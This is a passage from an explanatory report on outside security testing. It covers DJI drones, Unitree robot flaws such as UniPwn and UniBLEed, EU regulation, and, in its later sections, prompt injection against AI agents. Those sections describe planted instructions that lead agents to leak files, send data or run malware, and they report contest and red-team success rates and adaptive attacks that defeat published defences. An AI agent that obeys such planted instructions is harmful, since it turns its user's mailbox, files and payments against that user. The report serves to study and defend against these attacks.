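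| The agencies' decision | Separate from DJI, but with no published test | Separate from DJI, but convened by the White House | Separate from DJI | Could someone force the maker to misuse its access? |

The agencies do well on IEEE's criteria, which concern independence from the developer. But they reported to an administration that already had a policy of promoting American drones, and their decision cites that policy as a reason.

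### Where the data goes

OnDefend has the best public evidence on whether data leaves the United States. All the connections it observed went to U.S. addresses, though some went to content delivery networks associated with the Chinese companies Alibaba and Tencent. OnDefend suggested that DJI move services to infrastructure that databases identify more consistently as American.

A recording of traffic at the customer's end shows only the first server the data reaches. The traffic would look the same whether or not a server in Virginia later copied a flight log to another country. To rule this out, an inspector would need access to the servers and to the accounts of the people who run them. The test could also miss a function that stays inactive until the drone is near a military base or someone sends a particular command.

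The sample was also small, with two units of each model. That is enough to find a fault common to every unit, but not to detect tampering with only some of them. If someone had altered one Air 3S in every hundred, the chance that two random units were both unaltered would be 0.99², or about 98 per cent. OnDefend would have needed about 300 units for a 95 per cent chance of including an altered one.

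### Why one test cannot cover later updates

The controllers resisted every attempt to modify their firmware. That is good protection against outsiders, but the agencies are worried about the company that issues the updates. An update from DJI would carry DJI's signature, and the drone would install it as designed. An attacker who could issue updates this way would not need a vulnerability, so even a perfect test of the current firmware could not rule out a harmful update later.

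OnDefend acknowledges this limit and recommends a full test of every hardware and firmware version, and of any software release with major changes. It suggests testing software every one to three months, which would mean eight to 24 tests a year for the two flight apps alone.

Repeated tests would help only if customers received the same files as the laboratory. A maker under pressure could send a clean update to the testers and a different one to a single police department. To prevent this, the laboratory could sign each version it approved, and the drone could refuse any update not signed by both DJI and the laboratory. DJI could then no longer change a drone's software alone, although urgent fixes would take longer to reach owners.

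The ban may also slow fixes. Holland & Knight (2025), a law firm, noted that makers can usually make minor changes to authorised equipment by notifying the FCC, but that a listing probably prohibits even these. If the prohibition covers some software changes, owners could wait longer for repairs to the flaws OnDefend found.

### The dispute by late 2026

In January 2026, DJI asked the FCC to reconsider. A month later it also filed a *Petition for Review of a Ruling of the Federal Communications Commission* (2026) in a federal appeals court. The government replied in the FCC's *Respondents’ Motion to Dismiss* (2026) that the court could not hear the case yet, because FCC staff had made the decision and DJI's request for reconsideration was still open. DJI objected that the FCC has no deadline for answering such a request, so it could avoid judicial review by never answering. DJI asked the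 court to put the case on hold for six months.

The Defense Department urged the FCC in April to reject DJI's request, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Defense Department Urges FCC to Oppose DJI Petition Over Security Risks* (2026). On 19 May DJI discussed OnDefend's report with FCC officials. The agency's lawyers asked DJI to file the report publicly, and the FCC's *Opportunity for Comment on Ex Parte Filing by SZ DJI Technology* (2026) gave the public until 28 August to comment on it. The court case was still pending on 8 August, according to DroneXL (2026).

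The December decision had left many older models on sale. In July the FCC's *Public Safety and Homeland Security Bureau and Office of Engineering and Technology* (2026) proposed to widen the ban by stopping the import and marketing of certain equipment the FCC had already authorised. According to the law firm Akin Gump (2026), this proposal covers DJI's products, and a second covers foreign drones that meet a definition of "military grade". Timm (2026) reports in *The “Military-Grade” Drone Ban* that any one of seven capabilities would meet this definition, including thermal imaging, which rescue teams use to find missing people. He still described the rules as proposals on 1 December.

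DJI is also fighting its inclusion on a separate Pentagon list of companies that allegedly support China's military. The Defense Department is barred from contracting with companies on the list. On 14 August an appeals court rejected three of DJI's four arguments and left it on the list (DroneLife, 2026). On the fourth, the judges told a lower court to reconsider whether DJI contributes to China's defence industry. They found that the Pentagon had given no public reason for believing that it does, and that the lower court had been wrong to rely only on the unclassified record, according to *Chinese drone maker DJI gets fresh chance to escape Pentagon’s blacklist* (Godoy and Freifeld, 2026).

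## Unitree's robots: testing by uninvited outsiders

Unitree, a Chinese company, makes robot dogs and humanoid robots. Security researchers have attacked these robots uninvited, as Schiller and colleagues did with DJI's drones, and found ways for a stranger within Bluetooth range to take full control of them. In 2025 Unitree stopped answering the people who reported one such flaw. A year later it paid another researcher for a similar report and fixed part of the problem before he published.

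Outsiders have tested robots this way for about a decade. The security firm IOActive (2026) says it examined more than a dozen robots from several makers in 2017 and found nearly 50 vulnerabilities. Axios' *Chinese robotics manufacturer left backdoor in product* (April 2025) reported an apparent backdoor in Unitree's Go1 robot dog that let anyone spy on customers. Unitree later called it leftover code.

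### Testing a robot without its source code

Uninvited testers usually start by buying a robot. The security researcher Olivier Laflamme and a colleague split the cost of a Go2 robot dog and spent seven days attacking it. *From DDS Packets to Robot Shells* (Laflamme, 2026) describes two of the flaws they found. One was in the robot's internal messaging system, which accepted a program without checking who had sent it. The other began with data stored by the phone app. Each gave the attacker root access, the unlimited rights of the computer's administrator.

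Researchers can also copy the software off a robot they own. *The Cybersecurity of a Humanoid Robot* (Mayoral-Vilches, 2025) describes how the security company Alias Robotics took apart a Unitree G1 humanoid and extracted its complete file system. Programs copied this way are machine instructions without the programmers' comments, but analysis tools can turn them into a rough version of the source code. Researchers then look for places where a program accepts outside input and trace how it handles that input. The phone app is also useful because it has to contain the format of the messages it sends to the robot.

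Researchers also record the robot's radio and network traffic. Encryption hides the contents from anyone listening on the network, but someone with control of the robot can read the data before the robot encrypts it. Alias Robotics used this method to find out what the G1 sends to its maker.

A flaw in one Unitree model is often present in others. NIST's *CVE-2025-35027* (2025) lists two robot dogs and two humanoids that share firmware and the same flaw. NIST's *CVE-2026-1442* (2026) concerns the protection of firmware updates and appears to affect every current model. Sharing software saves Unitree work, but it also lets attackers use the same attack on several models.

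### UniPwn: four months without a fix

The owner of a Unitree robot sets it up by sending it a Wi-Fi name and password over Bluetooth. On 14 April 2025, the researcher Andreas Makris found that the robots did not check these settings properly and could run text in them as a command with root privileges, a flaw called command injection. The login did not keep strangers out, because all the robots used the same secret key and the login check was trivial. Makris and Finisterre (2025) published the combined flaws under the name UniPwn in *Unitree Robot BLE Service Command Injection Analysis*. They warned that an infected robot could attack others within Bluetooth range, so the infection would spread by itself.

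Researchers who practise coordinated disclosure often set a deadline so that the maker cannot postpone publication forever. In *Introducing the Robot Vulnerability Database*, Alias Robotics gives makers 90 days, as the organisers of the Tokyo car-hacking contest did. It argues that this pressure leaves malicious hackers less time to exploit a flaw.

Kevin Finisterre emailed Unitree's sales, marketing and personnel addresses on 14 May 2025, and Unitree created an address for security reports two weeks later. It refused to lend the researchers a robot or to attend a demonstration. On 20 July it replied that fixes would need a "full system iteration taking quarters or years". Five days later it began marketing a new humanoid, and the researchers heard nothing more. They published on 20 September, 129 days after the first contact.

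Unitree announced on 29 September that it had completed most of the fixes and would release them soon, according to IEEE Spectrum's *Exploit Allows for Takeover of Fleets of Unitree Robots* (2025). But *CVE-2025-35027* (2025), an advisory from AHA!, a group of hackers in Austin, Texas, records that recent updates had still not corrected the flaw as of 7 October.

Makris and Finisterre summarise Unitree's reaction as no acknowledgement and no timetable. But their own log includes a reply from the company that mentions known vulnerabilities in the G1 and estimates how long fixes would take. The log also describes two months of negotiation over the terms of disclosure, and does not record Unitree ever receiving the full technical details in private.

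#### Publishing before there is a fix

Hackaday's *Unitree Humanoid Robot Exploit Looks Like a Bad One* (2025) points out that when a maker does not act, publication can warn owners and tell them how to protect themselves. Unitree's owners could switch off Bluetooth and connect the robot only to an isolated Wi-Fi network. Unitree announced fixes nine days after publication, apparently in response.

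But attackers can read the same page. Makris and Finisterre released a working attack program with their description, when owners had no update to install. They could have named the affected models, explained the workaround and held the program back for a few more weeks. This would have given owners most of the benefit, although a maker can more easily dismiss a flaw that nobody else can reproduce. They could also have asked a government agency to mediate, as the finder of the PX4 flaw did by reporting it to CISA.

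Police in Nottinghamshire, England, were testing a Go2, and Makris told IEEE Spectrum that they ignored his attempts to warn them before publication. He has since decided to publish any further Unitree flaws without telling the company first. That is understandable after four months of emails, but it would leave owners exposed from the day a flaw is published.

### What the G1 sends to its maker

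Alias Robotics published its assessment of the G1 in the same month as UniPwn. *Cybersecurity AI* (Mayoral-Vilches, Makris and Finisterre, 2025) summarises the assessment together with the Bluetooth findings, and calls the robot a "trojan horse" that sends sensor data to outside servers every 300 seconds without notifying its operator.

The measurements support a narrower claim. In a ten-minute recording on 9 September 2025, the robot sent reports of about 4.6 kilobytes containing battery readings, joint temperatures and forces, the robot's orientation, and the state of its software. The full report's summary adds audio and visual data, but the shorter paper says the researchers' limited inspection could not confirm this. They did find that the robot was able to send sound and video, because it passed both between its own programs and had software for streaming video to a cloud service.

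The paper also gives a data rate of about 1.03 megabits per second for the main connection. A 4.6-kilobyte report every five minutes averages only about 120 bits per second, less than 1/8,000 of that rate. Either the robot was sending other data over that connection or the figure describes a short burst. A longer recording could show which explanation is correct.

Unitree answered that its robots work offline by default and need the user's permission to connect, according to Pandaily's *Unitree Robotics Addresses Robot Security Flaw, Update Imminent*. It said connected robots send only basic data, such as serial numbers and health status, to servers in Singapore or the user's region. The recorded reports are fairly close to that description. But the two sides disagree about consent, and Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues argue that the transmissions may break European privacy law.

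The paper is also inconsistent about the robot's security. It describes the G1's protection as the most mature the researchers had seen in a commercial robot, and a comparison table lists the G1 as having no hardcoded secrets. Yet one of the paper's main findings is a hardcoded key shared by every unit. An independent reviewer with the firmware could have caught the inconsistency, but uninvited testers seldom have anyone checking their work.

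The researchers told Unitree about their findings before publication but do not say when. If the researchers first saw the reports' contents in the recording of 9 September, Unitree had at most ten days' notice before the full report appeared on 19 September.

They also ran an AI agent on the robot to look for ways to attack Unitree's cloud service. A server refused it anonymous access, and the researchers did not go on to log in with the robot's own certificate. Buying a robot lets a researcher take it apart but does not give permission to break into the maker's servers, so uninvited testers have difficulty examining a product's cloud service, where Laflamme later found one of the most important flaws.

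### UniBLEed: a flaw in the replacement

By 2026 Unitree had apparently replaced the shared Bluetooth key with a separate key for each robot, at least on the G1 EDU, a version of the humanoid for education and research. Unitree's cloud service could recover a robot's key on request. Laflamme found that the service did not check whether the person asking owned the robot, so anyone with a free Unitree account could obtain a nearby robot's key.

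With the key, an attacker could reach the robot's Wi-Fi settings and trigger a buffer overflow, the type of memory error that the HACMS builders chose a special programming language to prevent. The overflow gave the attacker root access to the computer that controls the robot's walking. INCIBE's *CVE-2026-76640* (2026), a record from Spain's national cybersecurity agency, covers this Bluetooth attack. INCIBE's *CVE-2026-76639* (2026) covers a separate attack through the robot's local network, where the chatbot software let an attacker write files outside their intended folder. Both flaws affect firmware up to version 1.5.2.

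The second route has the higher severity score, 8.7 out of 10. VulnCheck's *Unitree G1 EDU 1.5.2 BLE GATT RCE via WiFi Provisioning Stack* scores the Bluetooth attack 7.7 and rates it as complex to carry out. That attack may still matter more to an owner of many robots, because one compromised G1 can attack another.

*Hacking Unitree G1 humanoid robots* (Laskov, 2026) quotes Laflamme's title, which claims root access to "any Unitree G1 humanoid robot within Bluetooth range". The official records cover only the G1 EDU. *Two Unitree G1 EDU Humanoid Robot Flaws Enable Root RCE* (The Hacker News, 2026) notes that nobody has confirmed the flaws in other models, and that Laflamme tested the spread on only two robots in one room.

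This disclosure went much better than the one in 2025. Laflamme found the cloud flaw in May 2026, and Unitree added the ownership check between 1 July and 6 August, about two months after his report. It paid him $5,000 on 6 August. He published on 27 August and described the cooperation as close to ideal, according to Paganini (2026) in *Hack One Robot, Reach the Next*.

The repair was incomplete when Laflamme published. The new check stopped strangers from obtaining a key, but the buffer overflow was still in the robots, and anyone who already had a key could exploit it. Laflamme says Unitree released firmware 1.5.5.0 on 1 September, which reportedly blocks the attack, though he has not tested it (Modern Robotics & A.I.'s *Hacked robots and AI codebreakers* (2026)). A firmware update protects only the robots that receive it, unlike a change to a cloud service, which protects every robot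 at once.

Unitree may have become more responsive because of the bad publicity over UniPwn, although it had already advertised for security staff in June 2025. Fixing the flaws that outsiders report does not change the practices that produce them, and Unitree's software still has similar faults. In October 2026, OffSeq's *CVE-2026-115995* (2026) listed another command injection flaw in the Go2, with a score of 9.4 and no known attacks.

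### A database of robot flaws

On 2 December 2026 the Robotic Hacking Community, a group linked to the hacker convention DEF CON, launched an open database of weaknesses in robots, drones and the AI software behind them. The group collected weaknesses that were already public, and analysed records up to 16 November. The security firm VicOne helped build the database, and VicOne's researchers also organise the group's Robotic Hacking Village, where people practise attacking robots.

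According to Modern Robotics & A.I., attackers could use 897 of the 1,134 assessed flaws (79.1 per cent) over a network or from nearby. Only eight (0.7 per cent) required touching the hardware. The remaining 229 probably need an attacker who can already run a program on the machine, the usual category between the two.

Only 255 records are specific to robots, so the 79.1 per cent mostly describes other products. Of these, 167 (65.5 per cent) describe flaws that attackers could exploit over a network without a login or any action by the user. The group confirmed fixes for 127 of the 255, just under half, compared with 90 per cent for AI software. Some makers may have fixed flaws without announcing it, but an owner can't rely on that.

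Counts of robot vulnerabilities, like counts of car flaws, depend heavily on what the collectors include. Mayoral-Vilches writes that researchers had classified more than 1,000 robot vulnerabilities by 2020, four times the number of robot records in the new database.

### What uninvited testing costs and covers

This kind of testing is cheap for the maker. Laflamme spent about three months on a humanoid that costs around $20,000, and Unitree's $5,000 is about a quarter of that price. Modern Robotics & A.I. puts his total bounties at $6,700, which is still little for a skilled specialist's time.

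Uninvited testers are independent of the maker in all three of the ways IEEE defines, since they choose their own methods, targets and budget. But Alias Robotics develops AI security tools, and its papers conclude that humanoids need AI-based defences. VicOne also sells security products. The wish for publicity may also help explain why titles overstate what the tests showed. Readers can at least check the published details, whereas they could not check the findings OnDefend left out of its public report on DJI.

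The larger weakness of outside testing is its uneven coverage. Mayoral-Vilches told IEEE Spectrum that researchers concentrate on Unitree mainly because its robots are available and affordable. A long list of Unitree flaws is therefore poor evidence that its robots are less secure than a rival's. Far fewer hobbyists own the Vision 60, a robot dog that armed forces use, but Spanish researchers found that anyone on its internal Wi-Fi could watch its cameras and steer it without a login, and INCIBE's advisory reported no fix.

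Uninvited testers start only after a product is on sale, so UniPwn affected robots that police were already trying out. No outsider had the power to keep those robots off the market until Unitree fixed them.

### The EU's Cyber Resilience Act

The European Union's Cyber Resilience Act, adopted in 2024, requires manufacturers to do security work that was largely voluntary until now. It covers most hardware and software that can connect to a network or another device, so it applies to a walking robot with Wi-Fi and Bluetooth unless the manufacturer built it exclusively for defence or national security.

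The reporting duties began on 11 September 2026 and also apply to products already sold. When a maker learns that attackers are actively exploiting a vulnerability in its product, it must warn the authorities within 24 hours, send a fuller notification within 72 hours, and submit a final report within 14 days of a fix becoming available. A demonstration by researchers on their own robots does not count as active exploitation, so UniPwn alone would not have triggered these deadlines.

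The act's main requirements apply from 11 December 2027. Makers must then have a coordinated disclosure policy and an address for reports, and must fix vulnerabilities without delay throughout a product's support period, normally at least five years. Under these rules, Finisterre would not have had to write to the sales department, and an answer of "quarters or years" would be difficult to defend.

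The act requires an outside assessment before sale only for certain listed classes of product, such as firewalls. General-purpose robots are not on the list, so their makers can assess their own products, and the first independent attack on most walking robots will still come from someone who buys one. A robot whose core function is that of a home security camera or an interactive internet-connected toy could fall into a listed class, but its maker can still avoid an outside assessment by fully applying the relevant harmonised European standards.

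## AI agents that can be hijacked by what they read

Programmers can fix a command injection flaw like the one in Unitree's robots by keeping commands and data separate. AI agents, which use a language model to carry out tasks, have a related weakness with no comparable fix. The model receives its instructions and the material it reads as one stream of text, so it can treat a sentence in a stranger's email as an instruction.

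### How an agent works

A language model is a neural network trained on huge amounts of text to continue whatever text it receives. By itself it can only produce text. To make an agent, a developer adds a control program that gives the model a list of tools it may use, such as a browser, a mailbox or a command line, and runs a tool when the model's output calls for it.

Suppose a user asks an agent to book a certain hotel in Paris if guests rate it above four out of five. The control program sends the model the developer's rules, the user's request and the list of tools. The model outputs a request to fetch the reviews. The program fetches them, adds them to the text and sends it all back to the model, which chooses the next step. This repeats until the agent books the room or stops without booking it.

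After the first round, the text contains reviews by strangers next to the user's request. Developers can label each part with its origin and train the model not to follow instructions in the reviews, but nothing in the computer enforces this learned habit. If a review contains an instruction to email the user's passport scan to some address, the model may send it from the user's own mailbox. This is called an indirect prompt injection because the attacker never uses the agent. In a direct prompt injection, the person using the agent writes the attack, for example a customer who wants a shop's assistant to break the shop's rules.

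The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a US government body formerly called the AI Safety Institute, regards agent hijacking as an old security problem in a new form. CAISI's *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations* traces the weakness to the lack of a clear separation between trusted instructions and untrusted data. A partition like the one in DARPA's quadcopter helps less here, because an agent that books trips needs the mailbox and a payment card for its ordinary work, and a hijacker can use both.

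### How testers measure hijacking

Many tests use *AgentDojo*, a free framework from the Swiss university ETH Zurich. It simulates four settings: an office workspace, a travel agency, a bank and the messaging service Slack. For each trial, the tester picks a user task, such as booking a hotel, and an injected goal, such as sending a message to an outsider. The tester hides instructions for the injected goal in something the agent has to read for the user task, such as a hotel review, and starts the agent. A program then checks the simulated mailbox or bank account to see whether the agent carried out the injected goal.

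The travel setting has 20 user tasks and seven injected goals, which makes 140 pairings. Testers need to check both the attack success rate and whether the agent still finishes the user's task, because an agent that refused to read any reviews would resist every attack but fail to book any hotels.

An average success rate can hide large differences in harm. CAISI tested five injected goals, from sending a harmless email to stealing and deleting the user's files and demanding a ransom. The average success rate was 57 per cent. Stealing the files succeeded less often than average but would do far more damage than sending the email. Getting the agent to download and run a malicious program was likely to succeed and also serious, because it would enable ordinary cyberattacks.

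### Old attacks and new ones

In January 2025 CAISI tested an agent that used Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which the AgentDojo paper had found to be one of the models most resistant to hijacking. The strongest of the attacks included in the AgentDojo framework succeeded 11 per cent of the time.

CAISI then organised a red-teaming exercise with the UK AI Security Institute. The team developed new attacks using some of the office tasks and tested them on office tasks it had held back. The best new attack succeeded 81 per cent of the time. The new attacks also worked in the other three settings, so an attacker would not need to know much about the victim's work.

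Both measurements used the same model. A developer who ran only the stock attacks could have published the 11 per cent figure in good faith, and a customer would have had no way of knowing how little effort it took to raise it.

### The 2025 public competition

From 8 March to 6 April 2025, the security company Gray Swan ran a public contest in which almost 2,000 people attacked AI agents for a prize pool of $171,800. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) reports the results. The agents were built on 22 models and appeared under false names, so attackers could not single out a company they disliked. The contest's 44 simulated scenarios tested whether an agent would leak private data, adopt a forbidden objective, produce prohibited content or take a prohibited action.

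The UK institute sponsored the contest together with OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, whose models were among the targets. An automated system judged each attempt first, and experts from the UK and US institutes could review its decisions on appeal.

The contestants made about 1.8 million attempts, of which more than 62,000, or 3.4 per cent, succeeded. Attacks succeeded repeatedly against every model and for every type of behaviour. The organisers' main measure divides successes by user sessions instead of attempts, which gives 12.7 per cent. By that measure, indirect attacks succeeded 27.1 per cent of the time and direct ones 5.7 per cent. The gap was widest for prohibited actions, at 36.8 per cent for indirect attacks and 4.2 per cent for direct ones. Contestants chose their own methods, so the two groups are not strictly comparable, but a gap in this direction is plausible because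 an instruction in a log file that the model opened itself is less obviously an attack than a user openly pushing it to break a rule.

The organisers found little connection between a model's resistance and its size or ability. Models from the same company tended to share weaknesses.

The organisers then selected 4,700 successful attacks as a benchmark and ran them against 19 models, some of which had not been in the contest. The models broke the rules for 20 to 60 per cent of the behaviours after a single attempt, and most came close to 100 per cent after ten. Because the attacks had already worked, these rates are a poor guide to a beginner's chances but a fair guide to what someone could do with a collection of proven attacks.

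### The arithmetic of repeated attempts

An attacker who can send one email can usually send 25. If each attempt has an independent 5 per cent chance of succeeding, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.95^25, or about 72 per cent. The same reasoning applies to a false road sign that stays in view for several seconds.

CAISI's measurements show that this calculation can be badly wrong. When its staff tried each of their five injected goals 25 times, the average success rate rose from 57 to 80 per cent. If the attempts had been independent, success would have been practically certain. Anthropic's results for Claude Opus 4.6, a model from February 2026, follow the same pattern, according to VentureBeat. When the agent operated a computer through its screen without extra safeguards, a single attempt succeeded 17.8 per cent of the time, and the success rate reached 78.6 per cent by the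 200th attempt. Independent attempts would have reached about 79 per cent after only eight.

The reason is that an average mixes easy cases with hard ones. Suppose an attack has a 10 per cent chance of success per attempt in half of all situations and no chance in the other half. The average is 5 per cent per attempt, but at least one of 25 attempts succeeds in only 46 per cent of situations, because repetition doesn't help where the attack has no chance. In a restricted coding setting, all 200 attempts on Opus 4.6 failed.

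Attempts may also not be independent, because an attacker who studies each refusal and rewrites the attack has a better chance of succeeding on the tenth attempt than on the first. A company that notices the early failures and blocks the sender lowers that chance.

When an attack targets many people at once, it hardly matters whether the agents' failures are independent. If a million agents read the same poisoned web page and each has a 0.1 per cent chance of obeying it, the expected number of hijackings is 1,000 either way.

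### Defences that passed their inventors' tests

*The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) tested 12 published defences against prompt injection and against jailbreaks, in which users themselves try to get forbidden material out of a model. The original papers reported attack success rates near zero for most of these defences. Nasr and colleagues achieved success rates above 90 per cent against most of them.

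The four kinds of defence were instructions added to the text to remind the model of its real task, training on known attacks, filters on the model's input or output, and hidden checks that the attacker is not supposed to know about.

The researchers adapted their attacks to each defence. In their automated method, a program proposes an attack, scores how close it came to succeeding, and uses the score to write the next one. Two of the reminder defences let through as little as 1 per cent of a benchmark's stock attacks, but more than 95 per cent of the adapted ones. For one of the trained models, the attack success rate rose from 2 to 96 per cent. The most resistant of the four filters still let through 71 per cent. Keeping one check secret helped a little, but it still failed 76 per cent of the time against an attacker who knew nothing about it, compared with 95 per cent against one with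 full knowledge.

More than 500 people also attacked some of the defences in an online contest. On a selected set of cases, the automated search succeeded 69 per cent of the time, while for each case, at least one contestant succeeded. This compares one program with the best result from a crowd, so it does not show that a typical contestant did better than the program.

The attackers in the study had plenty of computing power, and the program that attacked the filters could see each filter's confidence score, which a criminal might not. Nasr and colleagues defend this setup on the grounds that security researchers conventionally assume a well-informed attacker, because a defence that depends on the attacker's ignorance fails once attackers learn how it works. They still consider filters useful against unsophisticated attacks.

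Honest inventors can produce badly misleading numbers when they test their own defences. These inventors designed a defence with certain attacks in mind and then tested it with similar attacks, so the test was weakest where the defence was weak. Ghanem's covariance term measures this overlap. Many of the researchers who broke the defences, including a commercial Google filter, worked at OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, so the remedy did not require outsiders to the industry. The researchers had a different goal from the inventors and time to pursue it. They recommend that inventors spend time trying to break their own defences by hand, since inventors know best where the weak points are.

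### Results from 2026

*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Edelman, Rando and colleagues, 2026) describes another Gray Swan contest, limited to indirect attacks. In 41 scenarios, 464 people made 272,000 attempts against 13 models, and 8,648 attempts (3.2 per cent) succeeded. Contestants hijacked every model at least once, but some far more often than others, according to CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition*. Attacks that worked on the more resistant models often worked on the weaker ones too, but the reverse was rare. A company that chooses a weak model for its agents is therefore exposed to attacks developed against more resistant ones.

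The developers' own figures are lower. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety report released with the model in September, the model resisted 99.79 per cent of indirect attacks, up from 96.23 per cent for its predecessor. The failure rate therefore fell from 3.77 to 0.21 per cent. If attempts were independent, the chance that at least one of 100 would succeed would be about 19 per cent against the new model and 98 per cent against the old one. OpenAI dropped two older injection tests because recent models did so well on them that the results were no longer useful.

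OpenAI generated the attacks with GPT-Red, its automated red-teaming system, and used the same approach to train the model to resist them. The model may therefore do better against GPT-Red than against a person who tries different attacks. According to TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026), OpenAI reported that about 0.05 per cent of GPT-Red's direct attacks succeeded against the model's predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, but that more succeeded when they came through tools and outside content.

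Training against attacks does not always help. Zorz (2026), in *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection*, reports that training on more attacks left agents easier to hijack, and that a large collection may contain the same attack many times. This need not contradict OpenAI's result. Nasr and colleagues note that, in image recognition, training on a fixed set of attacks failed, while generating new ones throughout training gave real protection, though only against attacks of the same general kind. Repetition also makes the contest totals hard to interpret, because the 8,648 successes represent fewer than 8,648 separate weaknesses. Similarly, several teams in the Tokyo car-hacking contest won prizes with the same flaw.

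Anthropic reports in its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, also from September, that the model was its most robust yet on an outside benchmark of indirect injection. Earlier in the year, only 0.1 per cent of single attempts succeeded against its Claude Mythos Preview on the benchmark from the 2025 contest, according to *Prompt Injection Robustness*, an unofficial summary of the results. That is a large improvement on the models of early 2025, but the benchmark's attacks were by then about a year old, which had given developers time to prepare for them.

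People who write new attacks can still hijack AI agents. *The safety number that was zero until someone tried* (Heaton, 2026) reports that a firm hired by Anthropic ran 72 attack scenarios ten times each against the automatic approval mode of Anthropic's coding agent, and that 0.00 per cent of the attacks succeeded. The researcher Johann Rehberger then succeeded in roughly 60 to 80 per cent of a small number of attempts. If all 720 of the firm's runs were independent, it could have said with 95 per cent confidence that the true rate was below about 0.4 per cent. If repeating a scenario added no information, that limit would be about 4 per cent. Rehberger designed his own attacks, and both limits apply only to attacks like those in the 72 scenarios.

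PromptArmor's *FrontierBreach*, another outside test, uses long office tasks such as analysing a bond portfolio. The company reports successful attacks on leading models from every provider, including Google's Gemini 4 Carbon, which it says has not been hijacked in any other known benchmark. Just as Anthropic and OpenAI benefit from reassuring results, PromptArmor benefits from alarming ones because it sells protection against such attacks.

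Buyers cannot use these rates to rank companies, because OpenAI's 0.21 per cent and the contest's 3.2 per cent come from different attackers, tasks and models. They can compare tests of the same product, where the rate depended mostly on whether the attacker had designed the attack for that product.

### Who tests, and on what terms

Most testing still happens inside the companies. Anthropic ran the majority of the evaluations in its September system card itself. Outsiders work under several arrangements:

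| Tester | What they can see | Who learns the results |
|---|---|---|
| Developer's own staff | Potentially everything | The company, which decides what to publish |
| Government institutes | Attack data for all models in the contests | The institutes, which publish their own analyses |
| Hired firms | Whatever the contract allows | The client, and the public if the contract permits |
| Contestants and bounty hunters | The agent's behaviour | The organiser and the developer |
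| Uninvited researchers | What any customer can see | Anyone, if the researcher publishes |

CAISI helped design the analysis of the second contest, and in return it receives the data, including the contestants' strategies. CAISI describes its role as measurement and research, with no power to approve models. Employees of Anthropic and Meta helped write the analysis, so it was less independent of the developers than the government's involvement might suggest.

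The organisers gave each developer the attacks on its own models and the two government institutes the full set. The public got the test environment and 95 attacks on Qwen, a Chinese model, none of which had worked on a closed commercial model. Outsiders therefore cannot repeat the main results. Withholding the other attacks is reasonable because criminals could use them, but it leaves customers dependent on summaries by organisations that work with the developers.

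The contest has become a regular event. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), from the AI company Reflection, lists rounds in late 2025 and in several months of 2026. It also describes a three-week bug bounty, which pays people for the flaws they report and is funded jointly by Reflection and other developers. The targets are complete commercial agents, with their tools and control programs. These are closer to what customers use than a model in a simulated office. Unlike a fixed benchmark, a bounty also rewards people for trying new approaches.

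### A proposal for graded audits

A contestant can show that an agent obeys a hidden instruction, but not whether the developer knew about this weakness, how the developer tested for it, or whether a safeguard mentioned in the system card was switched on. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes that independent auditors use confidential information to check these things. They would audit the whole company, including how it protects its models from theft and how it uses them internally.

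Each audit would carry one of four AI Assurance Levels (AALs), which indicate how much confidence its conclusions deserve. AAL-1 is current best practice, in which auditors rely heavily on what the company tells them. Brundage and colleagues want all leading developers to meet at least this level. At AAL-2, their near-term goal for the most advanced companies, auditors would see more confidential material, rely less on the company's statements and examine risks across the organisation. AAL-3 and AAL-4 are not yet feasible. At AAL-4, auditors could rule out serious deception by the company.

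Developers have understandable reasons for limiting access. Training methods are trade secrets, logs contain customers' data, and a detailed account of a safeguard could help someone defeat it. Each additional person with access to a model also gives a thief another possible way to steal it. Brundage and colleagues accept that much of this information should stay confidential, and see that as a reason to show it to auditors rather than publish it. They point out that companies already show secrets to financial auditors, penetration testers and possible buyers under strict terms. For example, a few auditors could read the most sensitive files on the company's premises, then publish a summary and give the full report to the board.

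That reply is convincing on access, but Brundage and colleagues write that developers can currently also substantially influence the timing, scope and publication of any assessment that uses confidential information, usually through contracts the public never sees. An auditor with full access still cannot warn anyone if the client controls publication. The proposal therefore includes disclosure of financial ties, waiting periods for people who move between developers and auditors, and standard terms to stop companies from seeking out lenient auditors. A supervisory body could withdraw an auditor's accreditation. These rules would have removed much of the doubt about DJI's choice of OnDefend.

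The proposal calls for urgent work on alternatives to payment by the audited company, but leaves open who would pay. Some of its contributors also work for organisations that assess AI systems and could gain from a larger market. Brundage and colleagues warn that a correct audit conclusion can become misleading within days or weeks, so they want each finding to lapse when the facts behind it change. For an agent, a new tool or a new version of the model would be such a change.

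### What the EU AI Act requires

The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, has separate rules for powerful general-purpose models and for AI in sensitive uses.

Since 2 August 2025, developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk" have had to evaluate them, including by adversarial testing, and document the results. They must also report serious incidents and provide adequate cybersecurity for the model and the computers that hold it. The law presumes that a model has systemic risk if training it took more than 10^25 arithmetic operations. Developers have until 2 August 2027 to comply for models that were already on sale before 2 August 2025.

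The Act lets developers do this testing themselves. A voluntary code of practice, published in July 2025, commits its signatories to use qualified independent evaluators unless the model is no riskier than one already assessed or the company cannot find a suitable evaluator. Anthropic's system card lists the code among the regimes its compliance framework covers, and says that outside evaluators' findings contribute to the company's decisions about releasing models.

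The European Commission has had the power to enforce these duties since 2 August 2026. It can demand documents and require access to a model to evaluate it, either itself or through independent experts it appoints. It can fine a developer up to 3 per cent of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Unlike most of today's outside testers, an evaluator appointed by the Commission would not depend on the developer for permission or payment.

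The Act requires "high-risk" systems, such as those that screen job applicants, to resist attempts by outsiders to change their behaviour by exploiting vulnerabilities. Prompt injection fits that description. For most high-risk uses, the provider may assess its own system. The Act set 2 August 2026 as the start date for most of these duties, but in November 2025 the Commission proposed postponing them. The new dates would be December 2027 at the latest for uses such as recruitment, and August 2028 at the latest for AI in regulated products.

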